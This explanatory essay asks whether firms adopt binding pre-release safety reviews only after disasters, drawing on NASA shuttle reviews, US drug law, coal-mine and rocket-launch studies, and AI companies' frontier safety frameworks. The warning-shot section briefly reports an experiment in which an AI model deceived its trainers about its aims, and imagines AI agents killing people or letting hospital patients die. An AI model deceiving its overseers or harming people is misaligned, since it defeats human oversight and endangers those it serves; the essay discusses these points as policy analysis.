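# Whether firms adopt lasting safety reviews only after a disaster, and whether AI companies can do so sooner

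## What a release gate is and what the question asks

Before a new medicine, aircraft, car or chemical is put to use, somebody usually reviews the evidence that it is safe. A release gate is a review of this kind that a product must pass before anyone sells it, starts it up or uses it. The people who run the review can stop the product. Many industries adopted release gates late. In the United States, approval of medicines before sale became compulsory only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, in which a medicine killed more than 100 people, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues recount in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The companies that build the most capable AI systems have written their own gates before any comparable disaster. It is an open question whether those gates are as strict as the ones adopted after deaths, and whether they will last.

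### A gate at work: the space shuttle in 2009

In March 2009 the space shuttle Discovery left for the International Space Station more than three weeks late because a part had broken on another shuttle, Endeavour. On 14 November 2008, as Endeavour climbed towards orbit, flight controllers noticed an unexpected increase in the flow of hydrogen from one of its main engines. Another valve compensated and the mission went on. An X-ray in December indicated that the flow had increased because a fragment broke off a poppet, the tapered plug that regulates flow inside a valve. The break hurt nobody, but a loose fragment might have punctured a hydrogen line. It was a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused a disaster but did little or no harm.

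*Getting to "Yes"* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013), an article in NASA's magazine, describes what followed. Before each launch, NASA held a flight readiness review. The teams responsible for the parts of a mission presented their evidence to a board of senior managers and then declared themselves "go" or "no-go". The review for Discovery met on 3 February, with launch set for 19 February. The engineers told the board that they could not yet estimate how likely another poppet was to break, or what a fragment would do if it came loose.

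The board met again on 20 February. More than a hundred people sat through nearly fourteen hours of presentations while test results were still coming in. One engineer, Gene Grush, took a phone call and then told the room that the impact tests had used a particle softer than the real one, so the good results no longer erred on the safe side. The chairman, Bill Gerstenmaier, described how a delay would affect the station and later flights. Some people heard this as pressure and others as fair context. Gerstenmaier then gave the groups forty minutes to confer and polled them. The engineering and safety organisations opposed the launch, and Discovery stayed on the ground.

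Over the next two weeks engineers developed a way to find cracks with an electrical probe. Their earlier method required polishing the poppets, which made them unfit to fly. On 6 March the board approved a launch for 11 March, but an unrelated leak delayed it until 15 March. The gate accounted for twenty days of the delay, at a time when managers badly wanted to fly before a Russian crew launch on 26 March.

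### Who can actually stop the product

Three years earlier, NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin, had decided to launch a shuttle despite two objections at the same kind of review. Bryan O'Connor, the agency's head of safety, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, declined to concur with a launch of Discovery planned for 1 July 2006. According to the news site Spaceflight Now, they objected because foam could break off the external fuel tank and strike the shuttle, a risk that NASA had formally classed as "unacceptable". They accepted Griffin's decision because they saw a threat to the vehicle but no direct threat to the crew. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reported that O'Connor had voted "no go" partly to make sure that Griffin would make the decision.

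In 2006, the safety office could take an objection to the top of the agency, but it could not stop the shuttle from launching. A review blocks a product if the reviewers' refusal stops it even when the person in charge wants to go ahead. If that person can overrule them, the reviewers only advise. The 2009 case is less conclusive on this point than it looks, because Gerstenmaier accepted the refusal and nobody found out what would have happened if he hadn't.

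Objections recorded under a written review procedure do not always stop a launch. A NASA directive on pre-launch reviews specifies who chairs the flight readiness review, schedules it for about three days before launch, and calls for a signed Certificate of Flight Readiness at a later review. O'Connor and Scolese recorded their dissent on such a certificate, but the launch went ahead.

The shuttle reviews were an internal gate, which is run by the organisation responsible for the product. A regulator or another outside body runs an external gate. The usual model is American drug law, which *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes adapting for AI. External gates vary in strength too. The law that followed the sulfanilamide deaths gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug and no power to check whether drugs worked. Amendments in 1962 extended the period to 180 days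 and introduced clinical trials for safety and effectiveness.

An outside reviewer may also have no power to block a release. Brundage and colleagues note that British and American government institutes have tested AI models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But the companies take part voluntarily.

### AI companies and their frameworks

General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or programming computers. Brundage and colleagues call such a system "frontier" AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. The companies that matter most for release gates are those developing these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

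Since September 2023 several AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, policies that link dangerous capabilities in a company's models to required safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical form as an if-then commitment. For instance, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice to make a biological or chemical weapon, the developer must add tighter security, controls on use and monitoring. Twelve companies had such a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require these policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies have set the thresholds for these safeguards ad hoc and with limited justification.

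Some frameworks are release gates, at least on paper. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk sufficiently. OpenAI refers readers to its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 for how it makes such decisions. Under that framework, a Safety Advisory Group examines the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The group's position is roughly that of O'Connor and Scolese in 2006, who could advise but not decide. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave the decision to the company's chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". According to Bengio and colleagues, outsiders have no established way to validate such a decision before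 release.

"Release" is also harder to define for AI, because a company's own staff may use a model before any customer can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, therefore separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. A gate only before public sale would not cover what a model could do in the earlier stages.

### Three claims in one question

To ask whether firms become strict only after a disaster is to raise three claims together:

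- strict gates arise only after disasters;
- gates erode once firms or regulators have adopted them;
- something other than a disaster can produce strict gates earlier.

Whether an industry adopts a gate only after a disaster and whether the gate lasts are separate questions. An industry might need deaths before it adopts a gate, then keep it in full force for a century. Another might adopt one early because its insurers urged it to, then reduce it to a formality within five years.

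One strict release gate adopted without a prior disaster would refute the claim that firms adopt such gates only after disasters. Brundage and colleagues offer a partial example in the US Air Commerce Act of 1926, which required some certification in aviation. Industry leaders championed it because they thought aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal action on safety. The example is partial because standards rose significantly only decades later, after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956. An exception or two would not refute the weaker claim that disasters are the usual cause, so testing it requires counting cases.

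History is weaker evidence on whether something other than a disaster could produce a strict gate. Even if every strict gate so far has followed deaths, a liability rule or an agreement among competitors might have produced one sooner, and perhaps nobody tried. For AI, much depends on this possibility. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from, or too hard to interpret for anyone to learn from it. If so, a gate that only a disaster can produce may come too late to help. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too soon, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

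### Lag, lifespan and the four-part record

Cases can be compared by two lengths of time, the lag and the lifespan. The lag is the time from the first serious harm or known warning to the gate's adoption. The lifespan is the time from adoption to the gate's first documented weakening.

Erosion is the weakening of a gate, by formal change or in practice, while the hazard remains. Safety researchers use "hazard" for a condition that can lead to a loss that has not yet happened, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this distinction between hazard and loss to AI. If a firm stops using a poisonous solvent and then drops its test for it, the gate has not eroded, because the hazard is gone.

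Suppose a firm makes gas heaters for homes. In March 1990 a service engineer writes to head office that a valve sometimes sticks. In June 1994 a heater with a stuck valve kills two people. In October 1996 the firm rules that no new model may go on sale until its test laboratory signs off on it, and that the sales department cannot overrule the laboratory. In April 2005, as a cheaper rival gains customers, the board exempts "minor variants" of existing models from this rule.

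The lag is two years and four months counted from the deaths, or six years and seven months counted from the engineer's letter. Both figures are correct, but they measure different failings, so a lag means little without its starting point. The lifespan is eight years and six months, counted to the weakening on paper. If an inquiry later found that laboratory staff had been signing certificates before finishing the tests from January 2002 onwards, the weakening in practice would have come first, and the lifespan would be five years and three months.

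Four entries hold what matters about the heater firm, and the same four will serve for medicines, cars, aircraft and spacecraft, chemical plants and AI:

| Entry | The heater firm |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Two deaths in June 1994, after a written warning in March 1990 |
| Gate adopted | Laboratory signature before sale, October 1996 (internal, can block) |
| First documented weakening | Signatures before the end of testing, from January 2002 |
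| Cause of the weakening or survival | Not known for 2002; price competition for the exemption of 2005 |

The cause is the hardest entry to fill in. Board minutes may record the reason for a formal exemption, but usually nobody writes down why a laboratory habit began.

When a firm adopts a gate before anyone is seriously harmed, the lag can be measured only from the first warning, if there was one. These cases are the most direct evidence on whether firms can adopt gates early.

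### What a count of cases can miss

Disasters are better documented than the failures that release gates prevent. After a disaster, a commission takes evidence, publishes the memos and establishes when events happened, and historians work from its report. A gate that stops a bad product leaves little evidence beyond a late delivery. The public record of Discovery's twenty-day delay is detailed partly because NASA wanted to show its review process working, but nobody can say whether a February launch would have ended badly.

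This selection problem distorts the count. Anyone who starts from famous disasters and asks what came next will find gates that followed disasters, but will miss the gates that arose quietly and the disasters that changed nothing. The problem also distorts estimates of how long gates last. Investigators look for erosion mostly after an accident, so the gates with the best-documented histories are disproportionately the ones that failed. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* concludes that safety structures are sturdier when people build them before competitive pressure peaks than when they build them in response to failure. This is plausible, but the paper relies on the loss of the shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and a set of accidents cannot show how structures fared where no accident happened.

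Not every revision weakens a release gate, so the term "weakened" needs a rule. A workable one is that a change counts as a weakening if, while the hazard remains, the gate covers fewer products or risks, the reviewers require less evidence, or their refusal has less force. The number of revisions doesn't show whether a gate has weakened. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, and some of them may have tightened it. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its *Preparedness Framework* covers, on the grounds that it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that other policies dealt with it better. Those reasons may be good, but the change still counts as a weakening under this rule because the gate now covers fewer risks.

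If a gate has not yet weakened, we know only its minimum lifespan. If the heater firm had never weakened its rule, for example, the lifespan in December 2026 would be "at least 30 years and two months". Leaving such gates out of an average makes gates seem to last less time than they do. If two gates weakened after 8 and 12 years and a third still stands after 30, the two finished lifespans average 10 years, but the average for all three is already more than 16 years and will rise until the third gate weakens.

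Comparisons between AI and older industries are also difficult because AI companies document their gates unusually well. OpenAI has committed to publishing material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with reasons, within 30 days. A chemical plant that began skipping its start-up checks in the 1970s published no such notice, so its gate may appear to have lasted until the plant exploded.

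## The view that only a disaster makes firms strict

People who hold this view usually think that managers are responding sensibly to what they can see, not being careless. A firm that holds back a product takes an immediate loss, while the accident that the delay may have prevented remains only a possibility. Discovery's twenty days on the ground in 2009 were a definite loss, and nobody ever learned whether the delay prevented an accident. Until something goes badly wrong, a manager who wants to wait almost always has the weaker case.

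Competition adds to the pressure, because a firm that waits alone loses customers to its rivals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has studied AI for more than 40 years, applies this argument to the AI companies. Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* that Russell believes the chief executives of the main companies all want to "disarm", but that none can do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief executive.

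Only a rule that binds every firm would then help, and legislators have reasons to wait. Firms know that a rule would cost them money, but the people it would save don't know that they are the ones at risk. A disaster changes this because it gives the public victims it can picture and a company to blame. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, also points to the "availability" heuristic, the habit of judging a danger by how easily an example comes to mind.

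According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, the chief executive of an AI company told Russell that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because governments would then regulate. The remark is second-hand, and Russell, who wants governments to act, did not name the speaker. It is evidence of what one executive expects from governments. That executive may be wrong, and anyone running an AI company has a motive to believe that only governments could have acted.

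Scholars of regulation have told a similar story for decades. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) describes this "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event shows the public what an unrestrained market can do, and the outcry pushes elected officials to regulate. In the rival capture theory, regulation serves the industry it governs. The dramatic event can be an accident or a publication. Carpenter and Sin mention both the Bhopal gas leak and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which eased the way for the food and drug law of 1906. They complained that hardly anyone had tested the tragedy narrative because scholars so widely believed it.

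### The drug law of 1938

*The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, by Cavers, a law professor who helped to draft the first version of the law, describes a campaign that began in 1933, more than four years before the sulfanilamide deaths. There was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, but it took five years. The food and drug trades had businesses in every congressional district, consumers were hard to organise, and publishers feared for their advertising revenue. The New York Times seems to have put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. This fits the claim that legislators are slow to act without visible victims.

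The 1933 bill, however, did not require drugs to be reviewed before sale. Its drafters kept the existing system, in which the Food and Drug Administration policed products already on sale. Cavers thought licensing would have protected consumers much better but had no chance of passing. After the deaths, Senator Royal Copeland introduced a separate bill that barred the sale of a new drug across state lines until the government had found it "not unsafe". The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938, and a similar House version became part of the final act. Cavers judged that the deaths might well have happened even if Congress had enacted one of the earlier drafts.

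A law was coming even without the disaster, but the 1933 bill did not yet require a safety review before sale. The bill therefore doesn't show that the disaster was unnecessary for that part of the law. On the review requirement, this case supports the view that only a disaster makes firms strict.

The deaths did much less for the rest of the bill. Even while they were fresh in memory, organised interests kept much of their influence over provisions unrelated to the deaths. In March 1938 Congress gave the main control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, against the sponsors' wishes. In June the House approved a clause on court review that apple growers wanted because they feared strict limits on pesticide residues. The clause would have let a single district court block a regulation across the country, and the Secretary of Agriculture said that the old law would be better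 than a new one containing it. A conference committee then softened the clause.

A disaster can also help pass a reform that would not have prevented it. The 1962 amendments, which included a test of effectiveness, followed the birth defects caused by the sedative thalidomide. Yet *New Rules for New Drugs* points out that nobody complained that thalidomide didn't work. The test must have had other origins, and the disaster gave its supporters the chance to get it passed.

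### Crises that change the rules and crises that don't

*Policy Shock*, a book of case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, examines what governments did after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) argue that crises do not always produce significant changes in regulation, and suggest Hurricane Katrina and American mass shootings as examples. They also point to changes made without a crisis, such as the Acid Rain Program that Congress created in 1990. The book cannot be used to estimate how often crises lead to new rules, because its editors chose cases in which some change had typically followed. That choice suited their aim of learning how regulation changes after a crisis.

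*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), an earlier presentation from the same project, lists what separates significant change from cosmetic change. The first factor is whether the government had already invested in a reform that opponents had blocked. Change is also more likely to be significant if the harm is severe, if it has clear victims and villains, and if people think it could happen to them. Repeated events help too, partly because policymakers refine their ideas between them. The process often takes a decade or more.

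Wiener's list of responses to a crisis includes many that are not release gates, such as replacing officials, requiring disclosure, raising penalties and funding research. A government can do several of these and still let the next product go on sale without a review, so a count of "regulation after disasters" will overstate how often disasters produce release gates.

The best statistical test in this literature goes against the tragedy narrative. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (Kahn, 2007) examined votes in the US House of Representatives after five disasters: Love Canal, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. A news summary, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), reports that Kahn compared votes on 15 bills proposed soon after the disasters with votes on 380 pieces of environmental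 legislation from 1973 to 2002. On average, representatives were less likely to support the bills tied to the disasters.

Kahn's result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a disaster may bring to a vote a demanding bill that would otherwise have died in committee. Such a bill could get fewer votes than a routine one. The result does count against the idea that a shock reliably persuades legislators.

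### The dispute over warning shots

In debates on AI, a warning shot is a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe that might prompt action. Some people expect one to do for AI what the sulfanilamide deaths did for medicines. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022), the pseudonymous writer lc imagines a large technology company selling an AI agent that customers install in household devices, infrastructure or military equipment. The agents then turn on people and kill many of them. Everyone knows who sold the product, so politicians compete to condemn the company, and Congress creates a body like the Food and Drug Administration to oversee AI. lc thinks this particular disaster is unlikely, but expects voters to react to an AI disaster as they do to a nuclear meltdown, which they regard as something that should never happen.

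Several readers objected. One agreed about a large disaster but thought small ones were more likely and would change little. Another, Rob Bensinger, argued that a warning shot might even speed up AI development, and would fix the situation only if society was already close to handling the problem well. lc accepted the second point.

Holly Elmore, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks confusion is the normal result. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI system that controls machines in intensive care units and decides to let the patients die. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest, and the next such event seems less shocking. Elmore also gives a real example. Many AI safety researchers had said they would want development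 to stop if a model ever deceived its trainers about its aims. When an experiment at Anthropic produced behaviour of this kind, experts argued about whether it was what they had meant.

In a comment on Elmore's essay, a reader quotes the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition the worst did not happen, so people disagree about whether the event was a narrow escape or proof that the danger was small.

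Another objection is that the public might draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to advanced AI development, argues that an AI system far more capable than people would not fail in a way that left them time to respond. Any survivable disaster would probably come from a weaker system, and companies could answer that the remedy was a better system. The supplement compares this with COVID-19. Researchers still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but even the possibility did not lead governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

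Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides imagine different kinds of disaster. lc imagines one whose cause is obvious from the first day, as it was when one company's medicine poisoned its customers, while Elmore imagines one whose cause takes months to establish. A disaster probably produces a safety gate only if its cause is obvious early, and nobody knows whether that would be true of a disaster caused by AI.

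### When alarm led to international agreements

Governments' joint responses to accidents show the same difference. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months. Fallout had crossed Europe, nobody disputed its source, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and the standing to bring both sides of the Cold War together. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 produced no treaty, because the damage stayed inside the United States. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

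Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and industry held off regulation for about ten years. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then the United Nations had a forum for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. COVID-19 did far more damage, yet the pandemic treaty that followed took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

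Five conditions seem to favour an agreement:

- an institution that can bring governments together already exists;
- the cause of the harm is clear;
- the harm crosses borders;
- the main governments have reasons to cooperate;
- a workable remedy is ready.

These conditions come from a few famous cases, and they overlap. AI currently falls short on several of them. It has no equivalent of the atomic agency, and investigators may struggle to determine whether a model, its developer or its user caused a given harm.

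The two Chernobyl conventions oblige governments to warn their neighbours of an accident and to help one another afterwards, but neither would have stopped an unsafe reactor from starting up. Three Mile Island, which caused no immediate deaths, arguably did more for everyday safety. American regulators reformed operator training and emergency planning, and within nine months the industry had set up its own body to inspect plants. If "disaster" means an event that kills people, these reforms count against the view that only a disaster makes firms strict.

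### Does "most gates followed disasters" show that disasters were necessary?

The fact that a gate followed a disaster does not show that the disaster caused it, because in a dangerous industry almost anything follows a disaster. Suppose that serious accidents happen at random, once every five years on average, and that gates appear for unrelated reasons. The chance of at least one accident in the *t* years before a gate is then 1 − e^(−*t*/5). So 63 per cent of gates would follow an accident within five years, and 86 per cent within ten, even though no accident caused a gate. Since reform can take a decade, a historian has good reason to look back ten years for a cause, and will often find an accident that happened there by chance.

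A fair test would compare how often gates appear in the years after a disaster, famous or not, with how often they appear in other years. It would also need to establish, for each gate, whether a draft already existed, whether it included the gate, and whether it was making progress. In the case of the American drug law, the timing and the Senate's sudden agreement are strong evidence that the deaths brought about the gate in 1938, but they do not show that Congress would never have adopted one otherwise.

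Most of this evidence also concerns legislatures rather than firms. The argument from competition explains why a firm won't wait alone, but it doesn't show that only a disaster could make all the firms wait. If Russell is right that AI executives would like to disarm, they could ask for a rule that binds every firm, as aviation leaders did before 1926.

A single gate would refute the strict version of the view, but only if it had stopped a product at real cost before that kind of product had done serious harm. Whoever runs the test must decide beforehand what counts as serious harm, which industry it must occur in and how far back to look. Otherwise a defender of the view can always find some earlier accident and call it the cause. The claim that disasters are the usual cause of gates would fail if firms adopted gates about as often in other years as in the years after disasters.

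It would be good evidence against this view if an AI company withheld a finished model because its reviewers refused to approve it, while a rival was ready to release a similar one and before any catastrophe had happened. Publishing a policy would not be enough, nor would a delay that did the company no harm.

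## The view that lessons from disaster fade

A safety review adopted after a disaster must still work years later, when the people who run it are concerned with other things. Some scholars of organisations think that caution wears off by itself and that firms then drift towards the next accident. If so, a disaster would not make a firm safer for good, even if it led the firm to adopt a strict review.

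### How a gate loses force

In the first years after the two deaths, staff in the imaginary heater firm's laboratory remember them, and sales managers don't argue when a test takes longer than planned. But over time these people leave. In American coal mining, 37 per cent of employees leave each year, according to BYU, a university in Utah. At that rate, if everyone were equally likely to go, only about 10 per cent of the people present at an accident would still be there five years later. Newcomers probably leave soonest, so the true share may be higher, but most of the staff would still know the rule without having seen the accident that led to it.

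Meanwhile, people take years without an accident as proof of safety, though they are weak evidence when accidents are rare. Peter Madsen, who studies organisations at BYU, estimates that a given coal mine has a fatal accident about once every 250 years. Such a mine has a 98 per cent chance of going five years without one. A mine ten times as dangerous has an 82 per cent chance, so five years without a fatal accident barely distinguish the two. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) uses the term "spurious success" for a faulty process that happens to end well. Such successes make it harder to learn, because the outcome does not reveal the fault.

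Outside pressure also weakens. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*, Francisco Polidoro, a management professor at the University of Texas, explains that the press and the public turn to other matters, and that launching products or cutting costs comes to seem more urgent. At the heater firm, the sales department now asks the laboratory to sign off before it finishes the tests, because the last forty models all passed.

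By then the burden of proof has moved, even though the written rule hasn't changed since the firm adopted it. The sales department once had to show that a heater was safe, but now an engineer who wants another week of testing has to show that it is dangerous. The engineer usually can't, because the evidence would come from the unfinished test.

### Vaughan's and Rasmussen's accounts of drift

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in a 1996 book on the loss of the shuttle *Challenger*. It means that people come to see a departure from safety rules as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Before the accident, engineers had openly recorded damage to the seals of the booster rockets, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve.

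Vaughan's account differs from the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which managers knowingly break a safety rule because they calculate that doing so is worth the risk. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* recounts that the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. A fine that might deter a calculating manager will therefore have much less effect on one who thinks everybody is following the rules.

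Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, focused on pressures rather than beliefs. In a model published in 1997, he described everyday work as moving within three boundaries. Beyond the first, the firm loses too much money to survive; beyond the second, the workload is more than people will bear; and beyond the third, accidents happen. Managers push the work away from financial failure, staff look for easier ways to do it, and both pressures tend to move it towards the third boundary.

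People notice immediately when money runs short or the work becomes exhausting, but they often discover the safety boundary only by crossing it. Backup protections can make the boundary even harder to see, because skipping one has no visible effect while the others still work. Sidney Dekker, a later writer on safety, added that each small adaptation makes the next one easier to justify.

A release gate counters these pressures, but it needs money and staff time, so it is subject to them too. Both accounts are hard to refute from case histories, because anyone can describe a firm that has had no accident as still drifting. Testing them requires studying many firms, including some that did not fail.

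### Attention to safety at 146 drug companies

Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler drew a theory from the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), and tested it on all the companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. Of these 146 companies, 48 (33 per cent) had a serious drug error in those years, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*.

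A serious error could be a drug's withdrawal for safety reasons, the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to approve a new drug, or a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind of warning on a drug's label). The researchers judged a company's focus on innovation by its patent applications, and its focus on safety by its drug testing and scientific articles connected to new clinical trials.

After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested more and published more about trials. These changes weakened with time, which the researchers attribute to staff turnover, complacency, reorganisation, nervous investors and new executives. Polidoro says that no data point in the sample supported the idea that a company can be equally good at innovation and safety at once.

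Changes in these measures could have other causes. A regulator may demand more trials after a boxed warning, and a company that has just lost a drug may have less to spend on research. Either could produce part of the pattern even if managers' priorities stayed the same.

The study also measured attention to safety, which is different from a release gate. Throughout those eight years, every new drug still needed the agency's approval, however little its maker was thinking about safety. A release gate is partly a way to keep applying a lesson after people stop thinking about it. Fading attention therefore threatens a gate run by the firm itself more directly than one run by an outside body.

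The researchers counted the agency's refusal to approve a drug as a serious error, even though a refused drug may never harm the public. A refusal by an outside reviewer might therefore make a company more careful, as an accident does, but testing this would require separating refusals from withdrawals and warnings.

Liu and Triantis simulate the cycle in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*. Attention to safety jumps after a serious error and then declines at the rate *A*/*T*, where *A* is its current level and *T* is the average time that attention lasts. With no further error, attention falls to 37 per cent of its peak after time *T* and to 14 per cent after 2*T*. Safety knowledge follows attention with a delay. In one 100-month run with an error in month 20, attention peaks at once, knowledge continues to build for a while, and both then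 decline to zero.

Liu and Triantis built the fading into their model's equations and did not test the model on data, so the simulation cannot confirm that lessons fade. It does show how success can lead to forgetting, because better knowledge makes errors rarer and leaves the firm with fewer reminders. But when the simulated chance of an error depends on what the firm knows, the swings shrink and the firm settles with slightly more safety knowledge than it had at the start.

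### Coal mines and rockets

Coal mining provides the clearest figures on how fast lessons fade. Madsen's *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* analysed accidents at 20,864 American coal mines from 1983 to 2006, including 938 fatal ones. In the two years after a fatal accident, another at the same mine was about 85 per cent less likely. The effect then began to fade, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. Madsen had expected people "to remember a little bit longer". A minor accident reduced the risk of a fatal one by only 7 per cent, and only for a year.

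A fatal accident also reduced the risk at every other American mine by about 2.5 to 3 per cent. This probably prevents far more accidents than the 85 per cent reduction at the mine where the accident happened. At a mine that would otherwise have one fatal accident every 250 years, an 85 per cent reduction prevents about 0.007 accidents over two years. The whole industry had about 39 fatal incidents a year, so a 2.5 per cent reduction prevents about one a year. The wider effect grew stronger three or four years after the accident, which BYU attributes to tighter regulation, and then tapered off too. If that explanation is right, a lesson prevents more accidents, and lasts somewhat longer, once it becomes a rule for the whole industry.

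Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organisations that launch rockets forget lessons more slowly. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, describes their 2010 study of more than 4,600 launches, 426 of which failed, in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. They estimated that after one year an organisation kept 89 per cent of the knowledge it gained from failures, compared with 34 per cent of what it gained from successes.

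Desai said that knowledge from failure "stuck around for years" (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). The knowledge still faded, and if an organisation lost 11 per cent of what remained each year, half would be gone after about six years. The organisations also learned little from near misses. NASA investigated only briefly when foam broke off during a launch of the shuttle *Atlantis* in 2002, a few months before the same kind of failure destroyed *Columbia*.

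The difference between mines and rockets may lie in how each industry keeps its lessons. After a rocket fails, engineers can redesign the faulty part, and the new design stays in use after they leave. Madsen thinks that a mining death mainly reminds people to follow existing procedures, and someone has to repeat that reminder to each new employee. A release gate depends on both kinds of lesson. A firm can write down which tests it requires, but reviewers must still carry them out properly every time, and in that respect their work is closer to mining.

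### A flaw in the usual method

The launch result may be partly due to the statistical method. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* examines this method, which Madsen and Desai and several other researchers used. It uses the numbers of earlier successes and earlier failures to predict whether each attempt will fail. If a higher number of earlier failures is associated with a lower risk of failure, researchers conclude that the organisation has learned from them.

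Even if launches failed purely at random, though, this calculation would show successes raising the risk of failure and failures bringing it back down. When launches are grouped by the number of earlier failures, each failure moves the next launch into a new group. Every group except perhaps the last is therefore a run of successes followed by one failure, which comes when the total of successes is at its highest for that group. The running totals also behave like a random walk, so the usual test gives a significant result far more often than the intended 5 per cent of the time.

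The paper confirmed this with invented data in which nobody learned anything, then examined 111,719 American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. The usual method found strong "learning" in the transplant centres' records, but about twice as much when the researchers assigned the deaths at random. They then used a simpler test of whether a patient was safer if the previous patient at the same centre had died within a day. If anything, the next patient was at greater risk, though the estimate was imprecise. Deaths further back in the sequence made no clear difference.

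This result is a reason for caution about the launch figures, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The researchers did not reanalyse the launches, and they accept that the details of a particular study may reduce the bias. The transplant test is also a poor guide to slow reforms. Transplants at a centre were about nine days apart on average, so the ten previous operations that the researchers examined covered roughly three months. The test would not have detected an improvement from a review that a hospital adopted a year after a death.

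### What product recalls add

Recalls are much more common than explosions, so researchers have more failures to study and can compare firms that act by choice with firms that act under orders. In theory, an outside order may make a firm change its habits, or it may produce a defensive response that changes little. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, examined every recall by makers of passenger cars sold in the United States from 1966 to 1999. Voluntary recalls did more than forced ones to reduce later forced recalls, at least partly because firms learned less deeply when forced to act. The effect differed between specialist makers and those with a broad range of cars.

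This is only tentative evidence that firms learn more from internal gates than from external ones, because a company that recalls its cars early leaves the regulator fewer defects to act on. Its forced recalls could therefore fall even if its new cars were no safer. Haunschild and Rhee's study also belongs to a line of research that relates later results to accumulated experience, an approach in which the statistical flaw can arise.

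Injuries are a better measure of safety. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert studied 27 car makers between 1995 and 2011 in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*. Larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls two years later, partly because the cars had become more reliable. Brands with a high reputation for quality improved less, perhaps because they could treat a recall as an aberration. This period is too short to show whether the improvement lasted, since even the coal mines were still much safer after two years.

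How much companies learn also depends on the type of failure. *Learning from Failures* covers 7,984 recalls of medicines and medical devices by 108 listed American companies from 2000 to 2016. It uses the text of the recall documents to separate design faults, where the company had not known enough, from process faults, where somebody had made a mistake. Companies learned more from the design faults. This fits the contrast between rockets and mines, because a firm can correct a design once but has to prevent mistakes every day.

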